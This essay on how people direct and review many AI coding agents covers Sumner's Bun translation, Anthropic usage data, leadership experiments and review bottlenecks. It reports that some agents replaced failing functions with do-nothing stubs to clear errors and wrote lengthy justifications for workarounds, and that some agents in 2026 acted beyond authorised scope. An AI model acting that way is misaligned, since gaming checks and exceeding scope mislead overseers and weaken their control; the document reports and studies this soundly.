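When Sumner started on all the files, the agents were interfering with each other within about two minutes. They shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that can set aside or erase unfinished changes. He banned those commands and later divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

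The translated code did not run at first, and at one point it had about 16,000 errors. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with stubs, which do nothing useful. Agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped a few hours later.

He merged the new code into the main version of Bun when it passed all of Bun's existing tests. Merging did not release it as a finished version, so he and his colleagues could keep checking it. They have since found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced. One was a placeholder number that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects reached.

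Sumner's policy was to fix the process that produced bad code rather than fix the code by hand. This saves time when the same mistake keeps coming up. Suppose a correction by hand takes 5 minutes, and changing the instructions and checking the results takes an hour. Changing the instructions is then faster if the mistake would otherwise occur more than 12 times, which is likely in a job of 1,448 files. A single typing error is quicker to correct by hand.

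He also had far fewer things to follow than there were agents, because at most four workflows ran at once and agents did the first round of checking within each one. He read their output, looked for problems and compared a lot of the new code with the old.

Willison (2026), a software developer, found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. This supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already using the new version, but it does not show whether Sumner made it the way he describes.

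The job also suited agents unusually well. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and because they are written in a third language, they worked on the Rust version without translation. Someone who directs agents to write a market report has no comparable tests and has to judge the result by reading it.

### What happens while the leader is busy?

An agent can usually wait safely. A drone uses up its battery while it waits for the coordinator, but a coding agent waiting for an answer loses little except time. During Sumner's project, one slow search froze the computer's disk for minutes at a time, and the work continued afterwards.

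The fourth step of the argument is therefore weaker for agents. Suppose an engineer leads four agents and spends 40 minutes rewriting one agent's work by hand. If the other three finish their tasks just as she starts, they are idle for a total of two hours. This matters if a customer is waiting for a repair or if colleagues are changing the same code. If nobody needs the results until the next day, she loses very little.

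She can also check the agents' finished work and reject it before it affects anyone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would still take about eight irreversible actions in every thousand. One of Anthropic's own models made the estimate from single actions, without seeing what happened next. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering, where people can undo most mistakes, so the share could be higher for an agent that pays invoices or answers complaints.

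In 2026 some agents also acted outside their authorised scope, so a leader must be able to stop them immediately.

The agents' abilities also change with each release. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company during a period when Anthropic released three major models in about five months. They could not separate the effect of the new models from that of the developers' growing experience. An engineer who learned in September which tasks to keep for herself may be doing work by February that an agent could do. A new model may also fail at something the old one did well, as in the update experiments with Marvin. So she has to keep retesting what she knows about her agents, which leaves her less time to lead them.

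### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code normally requires the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work that follows one message from the user. According to Anthropic, beginners check every action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this explanation is right, people learn to use supervisory control without being taught.

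Some of the difference may come from who the experienced users are. The data cover people who signed up within the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions is a very heavy user and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Longer turns would also give users more opportunities to interrupt.

Most interruptions seem to be mild. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent of cases), which is a hint on the ladder of interventions. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 7 percent came from people who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the program or putting it into use, and even they were not redoing the agent's work. If that share also holds for experienced users, they interrupt for this reason in about one turn in 160 (0.07 × 0.09).

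Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. If an agent stops when it lacks information, the leader can watch it somewhat less, which weakens the claim that machines leave most of the adapting to her. But Anthropic concedes that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and each question takes some of her attention.

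The number of agents a person can lead this way varies widely. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1 percent lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026. By the fan-out formula, a person can lead only one more agent if each works for 45 seconds and then needs 45 seconds of attention, but nine more if each works for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes.

The third step of the argument predicts that people who understand an agent poorly will take over its tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, comes closest to testing this. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. A model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction for users rated as experts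 and about five for those rated as novices.

When a session ran into trouble, novices were much more likely to give up. Nineteen percent of their troubled sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Anthropic could not see whether these people went on to do the work by hand or dropped it.

The ratings measure knowledge of the subject, such as accounting, rather than knowledge of the system. They may also be partly circular, because one sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent instead of being corrected by it, and this is more likely in a session that is going well. The study therefore suggests that knowledgeable people delegate more successfully, but it does not show that ignorance leads people to take over.

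### Does skill at leading people carry over to agents?

If leading AI agents is a form of leadership, people who lead human teams well should also lead agents well. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested this with 249 people in a laboratory. Each person led six teams of three human followers and six teams of AI agents, and half started with the agents.

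The teams solved puzzles, such as working out why a machine had broken down. Each member had some of the clues, but nobody had enough to find the answer alone. The leader had to question the followers, combine what they knew, and then state how likely each of five possible answers was.

Leaders who did well with people usually did well with agents. The correlation was 0.67, or 0.81 after a correction for the randomness in any short test. This could be partly because people who are good at puzzles score well with any team. When Weidmann and colleagues controlled for puzzle skill, general reasoning and typing speed, the corrected correlation fell to 0.69, which is still strong.

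Good leaders of both people and AI agents asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers, but did not write more words. Leaders who expressed positive feelings got better results from people, but not from agents. Overconfident people were somewhat more eager to lead either kind of team, so an employer who lets volunteers direct its agents may not get the best leaders.

The experiment tested only part of a team leader's job. The agents answered questions but did no work that the leader could have taken over, and the leader never had to choose which of several running tasks to attend to first. Weidmann and colleagues have not yet checked whether their scores predict success in real workplaces. Anthropic's data on Claude Code provide weak support from outside the laboratory. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of confirmed success, slightly above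 that of software engineers. But Anthropic points out that managers may be more likely to tell the agent when they get what they wanted, which counts as confirmation.

Other evidence suggests that people should not treat agents exactly like colleagues. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write and edit the text, choose or generate pictures and send messages, but could not submit the finished advertisement.

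People working with an AI agent produced 50 percent more advertisements per person than people working in human pairs. Because a human pair contains two workers, a person and an agent together made only about three quarters as many advertisements as two people. The human-AI pairs produced better text but worse pictures. When the researchers ran the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times, the two groups' advertisements performed about equally well overall.

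The pairs with an agent made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17 percent more work. They sent more messages, and more of these were suggestions, instructions and plans. This businesslike style was associated with better advertisements in pairs with an agent. Friendly conversation was associated with higher output only in pairs of people. Greater delegation was associated with better text but not better pictures, and it made the advertisements more alike.

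This fits the advice to delegate according to what the machine does well. However, Ju and Aral randomly assigned people's partners but not how much they delegated, so the people who delegated more may have differed in other ways. Each person also had only one agent, so editing the text by hand did not delay any other agents.

### Review becomes the bottleneck

Agents can produce work faster than people can check it. Software teams usually submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges them into the main version. In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied set its engineers a target of doubling merged pull requests with the help of AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

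| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that got a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months. AI probably did not cause the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and other things changed in the same period. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by about 46 percent.

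Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. People reviewed roughly 211 of these, up from 89, but the number that no person reviewed still rose from 11 to about 99.

The first step of the argument therefore holds for agents, possibly more strongly than for drones. But the overloaded people examined the work less closely and left more of it to other machines instead of taking tasks back. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the danger here is misuse more than disuse.

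It is still unclear how much harm this did. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up repairs. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss faults that appear slowly and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also used AI enthusiastically, with no limits on spending, so both the gains and the pressure on reviewers may be smaller elsewhere.

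Studies of open-source software also find limited review. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), developers closed most pull requests made by a person and an AI system together without any explicit review. When they used AI, contributors with little responsibility for the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. The reverse was true for work done by people alone.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a smaller difference in the open-source projects of AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with a trace was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so a few very productive people may account for most of it.

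The time an engineer needs to review agents' work limits how many agents she can direct, no matter how long they can work alone. If each agent delivers one change an hour and she needs 15 minutes to check it properly, four agents take up all her time. A fifth would only add changes she has no time to check. If she directs four agents and spends an hour writing code by hand, four unchecked changes pile up, and she cannot catch up unless she pauses some agents, checks less carefully or gets help. Taking over a task can therefore harm the team's work even though every agent can wait safely.

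Sumner relied on automatic tests and reviewing agents to get past this limit. That works only if the tests and agents can detect the mistakes that matter, and they missed the 19 faults that people found later. He and his colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly. A leader could then spend her time on a change to the payment system and let a spelling correction go through without review.

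### How often do people redo an agent's work?

OpenAI's figures suggest that long tasks still need a human leader. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure comes from an AI classifier that OpenAI ran on its own researchers' sessions from roughly the first seven months of 2026. It does not distinguish a one-line hint from an hour of rewriting.

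In Sumner's project, one engineer led up to 64 agents for 11 days, but he intervened repeatedly by banning commands, changing the reviewers' instructions and reorganising the work. In both accounts, agents can do long jobs with human steering. One intervention could affect more agents in Sumner's project, because a change to his workflow applied to every agent in it, while a correction during a research task may help only with that task.

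Neither company's figures show whether the interventions were necessary. Researchers may have stepped in on tasks that the agents would have completed anyway, and OpenAI's figure for successful tasks leaves out interventions that did not help. Anthropic reports that its own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes, so intervening less may not have caused the higher success rate.

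None of these studies directly measures how often people redo an agent's work by hand. Anthropic counts users who stop the agent to take the next step themselves, but this doesn't include anyone who lets it finish and then rewrites the result in another program. Ju and Aral counted direct edits, but an edit can slightly improve good text or replace bad text. He and colleagues could see who submitted each change and whether a developer later reversed it, but not how much of the agent's code the developer had rewritten before submitting it.

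A company could measure this by comparing the agent's last version of each piece of work with the version people finally used, and recording how long they spent changing it. It would also need to record which other agents or colleagues were waiting during that time.
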